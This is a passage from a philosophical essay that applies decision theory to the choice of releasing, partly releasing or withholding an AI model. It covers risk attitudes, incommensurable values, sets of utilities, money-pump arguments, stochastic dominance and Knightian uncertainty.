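- *Let attitudes to risk affect how much each person's welfare counts.* Fleurbaey and Zuber consider this the other reasonable choice, and would treat aversion to risk as a burden even when there is no risk. In a version that Cibinel discusses, society might give 10 points to a risk-neutral person ahead of a cautious one, but give 2 points to the cautious person first. He finds it odd that attitudes to risk should settle a choice that involves none.
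- *Go by consent alone.* Society can rank one option above another only if everyone prefers it. Cibinel objects that this ignores how well off people end up. It would also leave almost every release unranked, because among millions of people somebody will always object.

For scattered harms that money can repair, a developer can avoid most of this problem by buying insurance. For other harms, a total that favours release is not evidence that the people at risk would accept the release, even if they believe every number in the total.

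### Caution on other people's behalf

A developer that releases a model makes a choice for people whose attitudes to risk it mostly does not know. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) sets out the main possibilities: the chooser may use any rational attitude, must use one particular attitude, or must defer to the people affected. Buchak combines the second and third, arguing that we should use a person's own attitude if we know it and otherwise the most cautious reasonable one.

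Buchak supports this with an example in which an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself, but she thinks you should choose ice for him, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. If you were choosing an ice-cream flavour for him instead, there would be no safe default, and it would make sense to go by what most people like. In the shoulder case, learning that most people would take the risk should not sway you if you know a sizeable minority would not.

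According to Mogensen, Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. That weighting means r(0.5) = 1/6. If r is a power of the probability, the power is about 2.6. In the illustrative table, general release then scores about −67 and limited release about 51, so even someone this cautious prefers limited release to withholding.

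Combining this caution with more pessimistic beliefs changes the result. At the 36% chance of failure that the optimist and the pessimist reached by averaging, limited release scores about −2, so withholding is preferred. Ordinary expected utility would favour limited release until the chance of failure reached two thirds. An evaluator who raises her estimate of failure "to be on the safe side" and then applies a cautious weighting function counts the same worry twice, and is more cautious than Buchak's principle requires.

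Mogensen objects that the principle covers choices for one person and does not carry over easily to a group. We defer to people's attitudes so that we can justify the choice to each of them. That favours respecting unanimous refusals, as in the coin-toss case, even when the rejected option would certainly produce a higher total. Pettigrew instead combines everyone's attitudes into one, with extra weight for the cautious, and applies it to the total. This would approve the coin toss that both people reject, and Mogensen argues that nobody can defend this as respecting their attitudes. *Rank Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* makes a similar objection to Buchak's wider theory, in which people choose rules for society without knowing who they will be. The theory can recommend options that everyone rejects, and options that are certain to lead to a worse distribution.

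Future people raise a further difficulty because a choice may affect whether they exist. Mogensen argues that someone who would exist in only some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so her attitude to the gamble is undefined. Pettigrew applies Buchak's principle to humanity's future, which might go very well or very badly, and concludes that an evaluator who wants the highest total welfare but is cautious enough could favour voluntary extinction. He takes this as a reason to distrust such arguments, not to recommend extinction.

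For a release that affects people now alive, a more practical problem is that withholding may not be safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an epidemic that would do 200 points of harm if the model were withheld, and none if it were available. Someone who squares probabilities would value withholding at −200 + 0.9² × 200 = −38, slightly worse than the −33 she gives to general release. Being cautious on behalf of others is therefore a reason to wait only if waiting is less risky than releasing.

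## What is left of expected utility when outcomes are incommensurable?

Optimists, pessimists and cautious officials can disagree about a release while all accepting the payoffs in the illustrative table. An evaluator who cannot say how much medical progress would make up for a loss of privacy cannot assign such payoffs. She can still calculate expected utility using a range of trade-offs, but she may end up with several options she cannot rank.

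### Why a small improvement may settle nothing

Suppose a model can find promising treatments in medical records and also work out who wrote almost any anonymous post. Releasing it would certainly bring a treatment for heart failure three years sooner and end anonymity online. An evaluator knows both facts and thinks release is neither better nor worse than withholding. Bringing the treatment forward by one more week would improve release but doesn't seem to make it better than withholding, so by the test of small improvements the two are not equally good either.

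The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this test the small-improvement argument, and Raz applied it to the lawyer and the clarinettist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually take such comparisons to be made in some particular respect. Release is clearly better for heart patients and clearly worse for privacy, and the comparison fails only when the evaluator asks which option is better overall.

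The gap in the evaluator's ranking has limits. She might favour release if the treatment came more than 15 years sooner, oppose it if the treatment came less than six months sooner, and have no ranking between those figures.

Her three judgments would contradict one another if she had to rank every pair of options or call them equal. With a gap in her ranking they are consistent, so they don't make her irrational. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal an incomplete ranking, and suggest that the arguments threaten rational choice, if at all, only when the ranking is complete.

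### Four explanations of the gap

Raz concludes that the options are incomparable, meaning that no relation of value holds between them. He also gives a reason to expect this in some cases. Most people would be indignant if offered money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being capable of companionship, and he does not think companionship is worth more. A citizen might feel the same about selling her privacy. Chang objects that this account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

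If release and withholding are incomparable, whether a developer can justify either depends on the standard for justifying a choice. A strict standard requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every other, so the developer can justify neither. Amartya Sen's looser rule requires only that no other option be better, so the developer may choose either.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that the options are comparable through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called being "on a par". Mozart seems neither more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor equally creative. But he is clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor, and a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, connects that one to Michelangelo. If a slight difference in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo must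 be comparable too.

In the release case, the series would start with a treatment that arrives one day sooner, which clearly would not justify ending anonymity, and each step would bring the treatment forward by another day. The argument assumes that no single step matters, which is doubtful. Similar reasoning would show that nobody can go bald, because losing one hair never makes anyone bald. Boot argues that small improvements support Raz's incomparability rather than a fourth relation. If Chang is right, a developer may choose either option, and committing to one gives it a reason to keep to that choice later.

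On Broome's view, it is vague whether release is better. Release is either better, worse or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. His main argument relies on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. A simpler argument is that we already know words like "better" are vague, so we don't need a new relation to explain why we can't rank the options. If vagueness is the reason, more research on the model won't remove it. A government could still decide where to draw a line, as it does when it sets an age of adulthood, but it would not be discovering a fact.

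Others think a correct ranking exists but we don't know it. The evaluator in the example already knows what release would do, so on this view what she doesn't know must be how much each result matters. She should then keep thinking and consulting, and meanwhile treat the correct trade-off as one more uncertainty.

### Expected utility with a set of utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that people may not always be able to say which of two options they prefer. They thought a theory without completeness was possible, using a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not work it out. In 1962 Robert Aumann looked for a single utility function that fits an incomplete ranking. If the evaluator prefers one gamble to another, the function gives the preferred gamble the higher expected utility. But it also scores one gamble above the other in many pairs she has not ranked, and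 nobody can tell from the scores which pairs those are.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, use a set of utilities instead. They drop completeness and keep transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. They prove that the evaluator's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions for which

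p is at least as good as q if and only if E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) for every u in U

where p and q are gambles and E(u, p) is the expected utility of p calculated with u. If some utilities in the set favour p and others favour q, the evaluator has no ranking. Each utility in the set is one admissible way of trading off the values at stake, and she rules out an option only if another option beats it on all of them. When one utility is enough, the result is ordinary expected utility theory.

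As Dubra and colleagues show, adding weighted mixtures of utilities already in the set doesn't change the ranking. An evaluator who uses a range of trade-offs between two values therefore only has to check the two ends of that range. The theorem does not establish which trade-offs are reasonable, and philosophers dispute whether gambles over incommensurable outcomes should obey its axioms.

### The illustrative table with an exchange rate

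Suppose every gain in the illustrative table is earlier treatment and every loss is lost privacy. The evaluator multiplies the losses by an exchange rate k, so that k = 1 gives the original figures. With a 10% chance that the safeguards fail,

general release = 90 − 60k

limited release = 72 − 4k

withholding = 0

General release beats limited release only if k is below 18/56 (about 0.32), and beats withholding only if k is below 1.5. Limited release beats withholding only if k is below 18.

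| Exchange rate | General release | Limited release first | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84 | 71.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 68 | 0 |
| 3 | −90 | 60 | 0 |
| 30 | −1,710 | −48 | 0 |

The evaluator thought the end of anonymity was as bad as losing somewhere between six months and 15 years of earlier treatment. If a rate of 1 stands for five years, her rates run from 0.1 to 3. Limited release beats withholding at every rate in this range, so she can rule out withholding. She cannot rule out general release, which is best at 0.1, or limited release, which is best at 3.

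More arithmetic with the same figures will not help her choose between the two remaining options. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes this point about AI systems that keep a list of unbeaten options. To act, such a system needs an implicit weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human judgment.

If reasonable rates ran from 0.1 to 30, she could not rule out anything, because each of the three options would be best at some rate. (Someone who gave privacy absolute priority would have no highest rate.) But if they ran from 0.5 to 15, only limited release would remain, even though the highest rate would still be 30 times the lowest, as in her own range. People can therefore disagree widely about the rate and still agree on limited release, as long as they all put it between 0.32 and 18. They would do better to argue about whether anyone could reasonably go below 0.32, which here means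 accepting the end of anonymity in exchange for about 19 months of earlier treatment. A developer that wants general release has a motive to claim that such a low rate is reasonable.

A developer that cannot settle its values may also be able to choose by testing its model, because better evidence about the safeguards changes the estimate of how much privacy is at risk. With rates from 0.1 to 3, general release is the only option left if the chance that the safeguards fail is below about 1.2%, and limited release is the only one left if that chance is between about 26% and 40%.

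The rule can also keep an option that nobody should choose. Suppose a shorter first stage yields +84 if the safeguards hold and −200 if they fail, giving it an expected value of 75.6 − 20k. General release is better than this option at rates below 0.36, and limited release is better at rates above 0.225, so the shorter stage is never the best option. It stays on the list because neither alternative is better at every rate from 0.1 to 3. The evaluator could remove it by keeping only options that are best at some admissible rate.

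Even if the gap is only ignorance of a single correct rate, she must justify the unit in which she averages the possible rates. Suppose she thinks that 0.1 and 3 are equally likely to be correct. Multiplying the losses by the average, 1.55, gives limited release 65.8 and general release −3. She could instead leave the losses alone and multiply the gains, by 10 or by one third. The average multiplier is then about 5.17, which gives limited release 368 and general release 405. The trade-offs and their probabilities are the same in both calculations, but the ranking is reversed.

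### The case for a single rate

A developer that accepts the table and chooses general release acts as though the rate were below 0.32. It might as well state the rate, so that others can criticise it.

A choice is weak evidence of a trade-off. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) considers someone who goes on holiday to Lisbon instead of Barcelona. This person may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or formed a preference by thinking it over, and the booking looks the same in each case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments which found that people do have incomplete preferences, so a single utility function is at best an approximation.

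A better argument for a single rate is that changing the rate from case to case wastes benefits. Suppose two releases would cause the same loss of privacy. A developer approves one that brings a treatment a year sooner and rejects the other, which would bring an equally valuable treatment three years sooner. If reasonable people can value that loss at anything from six months to 15 years, each decision is permissible on its own. But reversing both decisions would have gained two more years with no greater loss of privacy. A single rate would prevent this mistake. So would considering the two releases together, because reversing both decisions is better at every rate.

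The money-pump argument is meant to show that gaps in a ranking lead to a sure loss. Suppose a company's board plans a limited release and cannot rank it against general release, and adding a cost of $1 million or $2 million to either option would not change that. The board switches to general release, then pays $1 million to switch back. Each switch was permissible, but together they leave the board with its original plan and $1 million less. However, nothing forced the board to pay, since it could have stayed with general release.

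Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, constructs a sequence of offers that does force a loss. Applied to the board, it runs as follows, and accepting any of the first three offers ends the sequence:

1. Limited release at a cost of $1 million.
2. Limited release at a cost of $2 million.
3. General release at no cost.
4. A choice between limited release at no cost and general release at a cost of $1 million.

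The board reasons backwards. At the last step it might choose either plan, so it might pay $1 million for general release. At the third step it would therefore accept general release for free, because refusing would risk that payment with no prospect of anything it prefers. At the second step, its choice is then between limited release for $2 million and free general release. It cannot rank these, so it might pay the $2 million. To avoid that, it accepts the first offer and pays $1 million for limited release, which it could have had free by refusing three times.

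Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump conclusions are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. The crucial assumption here is that each choice should depend only on the options still open. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, an agent can avoid the money pump by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. A board with this policy would not pay for general release after refusing it for free, and would not pay $2 million after refusing to pay $1 million. It could therefore refuse the first offer safely.

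Gustafsson answers that an option the board can no longer have is like a sunk cost and should not affect what it does now. This is plausible for someone choosing between an apple and an orange, but less so for a public body, which keeps records and must defend a whole series of decisions. Broome allows a chooser to go back to a rejected option if she repudiates her earlier choice, as a new government might. He finds going back puzzling only if she endorses both decisions at once.

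The explanation of the gap matters here too. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity works against preferences that are merely indeterminate but fails if preferences may be incomplete. An evaluator who agrees with Broome that the gap is indeterminacy may therefore have less room to resist the money-pump argument than one who agrees with Raz that it is incompleteness.

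Even if the argument against gaps succeeds, it does not show which rate is right. Rates of 0.2 and 2 would both protect the board from losing $1 million to the pump, but the first leads to general release and the second to limited release.

### Trade-offs hidden in software

A developer could hand the weighing to an AI system, which would return a single ranking. Wang argues that systems designed to optimise cannot recognise incommensurable options. Many such systems combine their objectives using fixed weights, which always produces a winner or a tie. The planning software in a self-driving car, for example, adds up safety, comfort and progress using weights that engineers tune in tests, and nobody claims these weights express a defensible ethical judgment. Software that used a rate of 1 for the illustrative table would put limited release ahead by 68 to 30. A reader who saw only those scores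 could not tell that the order reverses at a rate of 0.3.

Other systems list every option that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. This avoids weights but cannot separate hard choices from easy ones. In Wang's example, the list would include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. A list for the illustrative table would include all three options, because each gain in medical research comes with some loss of privacy. One of those options is withholding the model, which an evaluator with rates from 0.1 to 3 can rule out.

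A language model can write that a choice is hard, but Wang regards this as predicting text, not weighing real options. Even someone who rejects that view could doubt that the model had found a case of incommensurability, because a model that gives two options a 50% probability each may be treating them as equally good or may be uncertain. Training it on people's choices does not remove the ambiguity, because people also choose when they have no preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a system with a complete ranking might steer people towards outcomes they have not yet formed a preference about.

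Wang sketches a remedy but does not test it. The system would contain several reward models with slightly different weights, and would prefer one option to another only when every model scored it higher. Otherwise, it would mark the choice as hard. This is close to the rule of Dubra and colleagues. Somebody would still have to choose the weights. With rates from 0.1 to 3, the system would reject withholding and report that it could not choose between general and limited release.

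The system could then pick at random, revise its own objectives or ask a person. Wang warns that letting systems revise their objectives could make them less safe and harder to interpret, and that people may want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves. Asking a person would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car, which has to decide within moments. A developer usually has longer to decide. OpenAI took about three months over each step of GPT-2's release, which would have left time for people to debate how to weigh the outcomes against each other.

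## Can gambles over incommensurable outcomes be ranked?

The evaluator with exchange rates from 0.1 to 3 ruled out withholding the model because limited release had a higher expected utility at every rate in that range. She was following the rule that one gamble is preferable to another if its expected utility is higher at every rate. This rule sometimes requires her to prefer a gamble even though she knows that, however things turn out, she will not prefer its outcome to the other gamble's. Philosophers disagree about whether she should follow the rule in such cases, and some take the difficulty as evidence that no outcomes are incommensurable.

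### A dollar in one of two boxes

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) introduced the standard case, which philosophers call opaque sweetening. Suppose you have no preference between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and adding a dollar to either would not make you prefer it. Out of your sight, someone tosses a coin to decide which holiday voucher goes in the left box and which goes in the right, then adds a dollar to the right box. You may take one box without looking inside.

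| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Skiing and $1 | Beach and $1 |
| Left box | Beach | Skiing |

Each box gives a 50% chance of each holiday, and the right box adds a dollar. The right box therefore *stochastically dominates* the left one. For every possible result, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good, and for some results it gives a higher chance. Every admissible utility function also gives the right box a higher average utility, because of the extra dollar. But if the coin landed heads, you are choosing between skiing with a dollar and the beach, and you have no preference between those. If it landed tails, the holidays are swapped and you again have no preference.

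Hare leans towards judging each option by its prospects, meaning its possible outcomes and their probabilities. On that view you must take the right box, because the dollar is a reason to take it and you know of no reason to take the left one instead. He also imagines a single box that holds one of the two vouchers, and you can take the box with or without a dollar. Anyone would take the dollar, and the prospects are the same as with two boxes. Ralf Bader and Wlodek Rabinowicz also reject the idea that comparing the boxes state by state makes the left one acceptable.

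Schoenfield defends that idea in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (2014). She describes a donor with a large sum in cash who cannot rank a meals programme against an arts programme. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. The donor could also give a lift to a man walking east with a heavy suitcase. Every admissible utility function favours driving east. Schoenfield thinks the donor may drive either way, because neither trip can turn out better than the other. In her view, we care about expected value only as a means of getting things of value, so requiring the donor to drive east makes a fetish of expected value.

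Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, reach the same conclusion from the principle that you may choose an option if its outcome is no worse than the alternatives' in any state. They also deny that the dollar is a separate reason to choose the box that holds it. In their counterexample, one box holds a voucher for a formal clothes shop and the other a voucher for a casual one, and the right box also holds a dollar. If a coin lands heads, the casual voucher is in the left box and each box also gets a suit. If it lands tails, the vouchers are swapped and there are no suits. You would like a suit with the casual voucher far more than any other result, so you should take the left box, even though the right one offers the same chance of each separate prize plus a dollar. The example damages Hare's first argument, but it does not count against judging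 options by their prospects, because only the left box offers a chance of getting the suit and the casual voucher together.

Doody (2019), in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, presents a case that is harder for Hare's view. You can pay 10 cents for the box with the dollar, or roll a die for free. If you roll a one you get the other box, and otherwise you get the box with the dollar. Paying leaves you 90 cents for certain, while rolling gives you about 83 cents on average, so paying has the better prospects. But rolling, which Hare's view forbids, has something in its favor, because it cannot turn out worse. Five times in six you get the same holiday and keep your 10 cents, and otherwise you get the other holiday, which you do not rank below the first. Doody concludes that you may roll.

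### The reply from stochastic dominance

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that gambles should be judged by their prospects. They first answer the argument from full information, according to which you are free not to prefer the right one of Hare's boxes now because you know you would not prefer it if you could see inside them.

But we cannot always adopt attitudes that we know we would have with more information. Suppose both boxes hold the skiing voucher and a coin flip decides which one gets the dollar. You will prefer one box once you see inside, but for now you should be indifferent. Or suppose you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. With full information you would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but betting may still be irrational. Anyone who relies on the argument has to explain why we may defer to a future lack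 of preference but not to these other attitudes, and Francis and Gustafsson find no good explanation.

Another defence is that only final outcomes matter, so a state in which you prefer neither outcome should count for nothing. You should then prefer any gamble that is better in one state and worse in none. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads in a circle. Take three equally likely states:

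| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Skiing and $1 | Beach | Skiing |
| Second gamble | Skiing | Skiing and $1 | Beach |
| Third gamble | Beach | Skiing | Skiing and $1 |

The first gamble beats the second in state 1, the second beats the third in state 2, and the third beats the first in state 3. No other comparison yields a preference. Doody rejects the principle for this reason and claims only that you may choose such a gamble, not that you must prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson reply that Doody's reasons for the weaker claim would also support the stronger one.

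Their own argument starts from an easy comparison. Suppose a coin toss gives you either a skiing holiday or food poisoning. It should not matter which side of the coin brings which result, and the same goes for a beach holiday and food poisoning. Now list the results in three equally likely states and swap two at a time:

1. skiing, beach, poisoning
2. poisoning, beach, skiing
3. beach, poisoning, skiing
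4. beach, skiing, poisoning

Each swap makes food poisoning and a holiday trade places in the list, so you should be indifferent to each swap. The first and last lists differ only in the order of the two holidays. So it doesn't matter which side of the coin brings which holiday, and the left box is as good as the right box would be without its dollar. The dollar makes the right box better, so you should take that one.

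This argument uses transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets us ignore any state in which two gambles have the same result. Someone with the preferences that Allais described violates the sure-thing principle and can reject the argument. She need not reject the conclusion, though, because risk-weighted expected utility also respects stochastic dominance. The case for the right box therefore seems better, although anyone who accepts it has to forbid Doody's die roll.

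### A job offer and a basket of fruit

Someone who takes the right box can still accept *Negative Dominance*, a weaker limit on what counts as a better gamble. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The right box meets this condition because skiing with a dollar is better than skiing without one.

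Francis and Gustafsson reject this principle too. In their example, you can take a job with a plain package of $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday, or with a mystery package that is equally likely to be $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. If you think a day off is worth between $1,000 and $4,000, you cannot rank the plain package against either result of the mystery package. The plain package beats $100,000 and 55 days only if a day is worth less than $3,000, and it beats $200,000 and 5 days only if a day is worth more than about $1,333. But the mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the plain one is better in expectation on both pay and holidays. If you value both at a steady rate, you will presumably prefer the plain package, which violates Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson turn the charge of fetishism against Negative Dominance, because anyone who follows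 it looks at the overall ranking of outcomes and neglects the pay and holidays that the ranking is about.

Negative Dominance is still intuitive. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, considers a shopper who can give up two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges, and cannot rank either swap against keeping what she has. A coin toss between the swaps gives her, on average, one more apple and one more orange. But she will go home with the result of one swap or the other, and she prefers neither to what she has, so it is hard to see why she should prefer the toss.

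Lederman proves that the independence axiom would make her prefer it. He assumes that she values each fruit at a steady rate when the amount of the other stays fixed.

1. A coin toss between gaining and losing four apples is as good as no change. So is the same toss with oranges.
2. By independence, an equal mixture of the two tosses is also as good as no change. It has four equally likely results: four more apples, four fewer apples, four more oranges or four fewer oranges.
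3. Add four oranges to the result that costs her four apples, and four apples to the result that costs her four oranges. By independence, the mixture is now better than no change.
4. In two of the four results, she gains four oranges and either loses four apples or loses none. Together these are as good as gaining four oranges and losing two apples. The other two results are likewise as good as gaining four apples and losing two oranges.

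The mixture is therefore as good as the coin toss between the swaps, which must be better than no change. The conflict remains even if she is cautious or values each additional apple less. Lederman shows that she can consistently keep Negative Dominance by giving up independence. But the set of admissible utilities depends on independence as an axiom, so an evaluator who gave it up could no longer rank options by checking their expected utility at every exchange rate.

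### Two people and one coin

In *Share the Sugar*, later renamed *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use Negative Dominance to argue that no lives are incommensurable. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incommensurable, and would still be if the artist were paid slightly more. A coin toss decides Ann's and Ben's careers.

| | Heads | Tails |
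|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Ann an artist, Ben a banker | Ann a banker, Ben an artist |
| Second gamble | Both artists, Ann slightly better paid | Both bankers |

Both gambles give each person an even chance of each career. The only difference in anyone's prospects is that Ann would earn slightly more as an artist under the second. The second gamble is therefore better by a principle the authors call *Personal Good*. When each person is equally likely to exist under both gambles, the principle ranks one gamble as better overall if it gives everyone prospects at least as good and gives somebody better ones.

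Negative Dominance implies that the second gamble is not better, because none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first. If two outcomes differ only in whether Ben is an artist or a banker, and those lives are incommensurable, then the outcomes should be incommensurable too. So two artists are incommensurable with one artist and one banker, and so are two bankers, even with Ann's small pay rise. Anyone who accepts both principles and these assumptions about how incommensurability behaves has to deny that the two lives are incommensurable.

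Personal Good is a weak form of the ex ante Pareto principle. Under it, one prospect is better for a person than another only if it stochastically dominates the other, so the ranking does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk. The principle also avoids spurious unanimity, because all the prospects are based on the same probabilities.

Hedden argues in *Parity and Pareto* that rankings become circular if one outcome counts as better than another whenever it is better for someone and not worse for anyone. The circle of holiday gambles becomes an example if the columns stand for three people instead of three states. Suppose Ann and Ben are both artists in one outcome, while in the other Ann is a lower-paid artist and Ben is a banker. The first is better for Ann and no worse for Ben, but if Hedden is right, that isn't enough to show that it is better overall.

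Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to incommensurability that does not come from individual lives, such as a conflict between total welfare and equality. Two groups replace Ann and Ben, and two distributions of welfare replace the careers. This version assumes that swapping one distribution for the other within a group makes the outcomes incommensurable, whatever happens to everyone else. The assumption may fail for a lasting concentration of power, because that harm is hard to confine to one group. Tarsney and colleagues reply that they need only one set of distributions with the right structure, and they doubt that a plausible theory of incommensurable outcomes could avoid having one.

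### What a defender of incommensurability can give up

One response is to accept the conclusion and rank all outcomes. Tarsney and colleagues prove, with a few further assumptions, that a complete ranking of outcomes extends to all gambles with finitely many outcomes and probabilities that can be written as fractions. They replace the people in each state with different people in an equally good outcome, then move everyone into a single state without changing anybody's chances. Comparing two gambles then reduces to comparing two large populations. So reasonable disagreement about risk would no longer justify leaving two such gambles unranked.

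A defender of incommensurability could instead give up Personal Good, as Bader says he would. People who care about equal results already have a reason to reject it, because it can favour a gamble that is certain to leave one person much better off than another. Others doubt that a chance of something good is good for a person who never gets it. But neither reason has much to do with incommensurability, and in the case of Ann and Ben the second gamble always leads to the more equal careers.

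Tarsney and colleagues think it is most natural to replace Negative Dominance with a weaker principle. Under this principle, one gamble could be better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first beats some outcome of the second, though which outcomes these are could vary between completions. The job offer meets this condition. The plain package beats $100,000 and 55 days if a day off is worth less than $3,000, and it beats $200,000 and 5 days if a day off is worth more than $1,333, so it beats at least one of them whatever a day off is worth.

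The weaker principle suits Broome's view of incommensurability better than Raz's, because Raz thinks there is no complete ranking to settle. Giving up Negative Dominance also means giving up the positions of Schoenfield and of Bales and colleagues, because their state-by-state reasoning implies it. The set of admissible utilities can be kept. In *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) combine it with a Pareto principle about prospects and obtain a form of utilitarianism that applies even when the number of people varies.

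There is also some reason to doubt that both principles always hold, even if every outcome can be ranked. Tarsney and colleagues describe a gamble with no upper limit on the number of people. In the first state, one person exists and has a bad life. In the second, she has a good life and two new people have bad ones. In the third, those three have good lives and four new people have bad ones, and so on. Bad lives outnumber good ones by one in every state, but the probabilities of the states (1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on) give each person, if she exists, a two-thirds chance of a good life. A second gamble swaps the good and bad lives, which makes everyone's prospects worse but total welfare positive in every state. Personal Good implies that the first gamble is better, while Negative Dominance, combined with adding up welfare, implies that it is not. No model release will involve unlimited numbers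 of people, but the case makes it less surprising that the principles also conflict when the numbers are small.

### Two release plans

These philosophers' principles apply to AI releases, though none of them discusses the subject. Suppose the model from the earlier example, which would bring a treatment three years sooner and end online anonymity, has these effects only in countries where the developer releases it. Under a one-country plan, the developer tosses a coin to decide which of two countries with equal populations gets the model. Under a joint plan, it tosses a coin to decide whether both countries get the model or neither does. Releasing it in both would bring the treatment one more week forward.

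Every citizen has an even chance of living with the model under either plan, and the joint plan adds a week. The totals for the two countries, in years of earlier treatment, depend on where in her range of six months to 15 years the evaluator puts the loss of anonymity:

| Result | Loss of anonymity counts as 1 year | Loss of anonymity counts as 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One-country plan, heads or tails | 2 | −7 |
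| Joint plan, both countries get the model | 4.04 | −13.96 |
| Joint plan, neither country gets it | 0 | 0 |
| Joint plan, average | 2.02 | −6.98 |

She cannot rank either outcome of the joint plan against the outcome of the one-country plan, because the order reverses between the two columns. On average, though, the joint plan is ahead by the extra week at every value in her range. Whether she can recommend it to the whole population depends on which principle she accepts:

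| Principle | Is the joint plan better overall? |
|---|---|
| Personal Good | Yes, because everyone's prospects improve |
| Higher expected utility at every admissible rate | Yes, by one week |
| Stochastic dominance, applied to overall outcomes | No answer, because she cannot compare the outcomes |
| Negative Dominance | No, because neither of its outcomes is better |
| The permission principle of Bales and colleagues | No answer, but the developer may choose either plan |

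The weaker replacement for Negative Dominance allows the recommendation. Releasing the model in both countries is better than releasing it in one if the loss counts as less than three years, and releasing it in neither is better than releasing it in one if the loss counts as more than three.

Personal Good also rules out caution about the total, which makes it more demanding than it first appears. Suppose the loss counts as one year and an official weights improvements by the square of their probability. The joint plan scores 0.5² × 4.04 = 1.01, against 2 for the one-country plan, which is certain, so the official prefers the one-country plan. Yet every citizen has better prospects under the joint plan, whatever their own attitude to risk. An evaluator who uses Personal Good to rank the plans must therefore reject the official's ranking.

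The evaluator can still rank limited release above withholding in the illustrative table. If the safeguards hold, limited release brings earlier treatment with no loss of privacy, which is better than withholding at every exchange rate, so the ranking satisfies Negative Dominance. The disagreement matters when even a successful release would combine gains and losses that she cannot weigh against each other.

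## What if the probability or size of a harm cannot be estimated?

We know the odds in the gambles over holidays and careers because a coin decides them, but we have no such odds for whether a model's safeguards will fail. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues had too little evidence to calculate an expected harm. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called a situation *risk* when people can work out a probability from the set-up, as with dice, or from a record of similar cases, and *uncertainty* when they can do neither. A champagne maker loses some bottles that burst in the cellar, but the share hardly changes from year to year, so the maker can add the loss to the price. Someone who starts a new kind of business has no record of similar cases to use.

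### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and for them Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to how anyone should choose. They can find the evaluator's probability that the safeguards will fail by asking whether she would rather win a prize if they fail or if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she prefers the urn when it holds 20 red balls, and prefers to bet on failure when it holds five, she should be indifferent at some number in between. That number, in percent, is her probability of failure. She has to decide about the release anyway, and if her decisions obey Savage's axioms, she is choosing as if she had assigned a probability to failure.

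In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that no single probability fits. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they put the chance of black below one third. Many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Yellow wins both of those bets, so this choice suggests that they put the chance of black above one third. Each time, they choose the bet with known odds.

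Strict Bayesians call this a mistake. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) describes them as holding that a rational person always has an exact probability, even if she can describe it only roughly. Others, whom he calls quasi-Bayesians, think she may not have one. Bradley sides with the quasi-Bayesians and criticises the main arguments for the strict view. One of these is that a person whose betting odds break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But the argument assumes that there is a single price at which she would take either side of a bet, and someone with a range of probabilities can turn both sides down.

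### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not act on anybody's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics.

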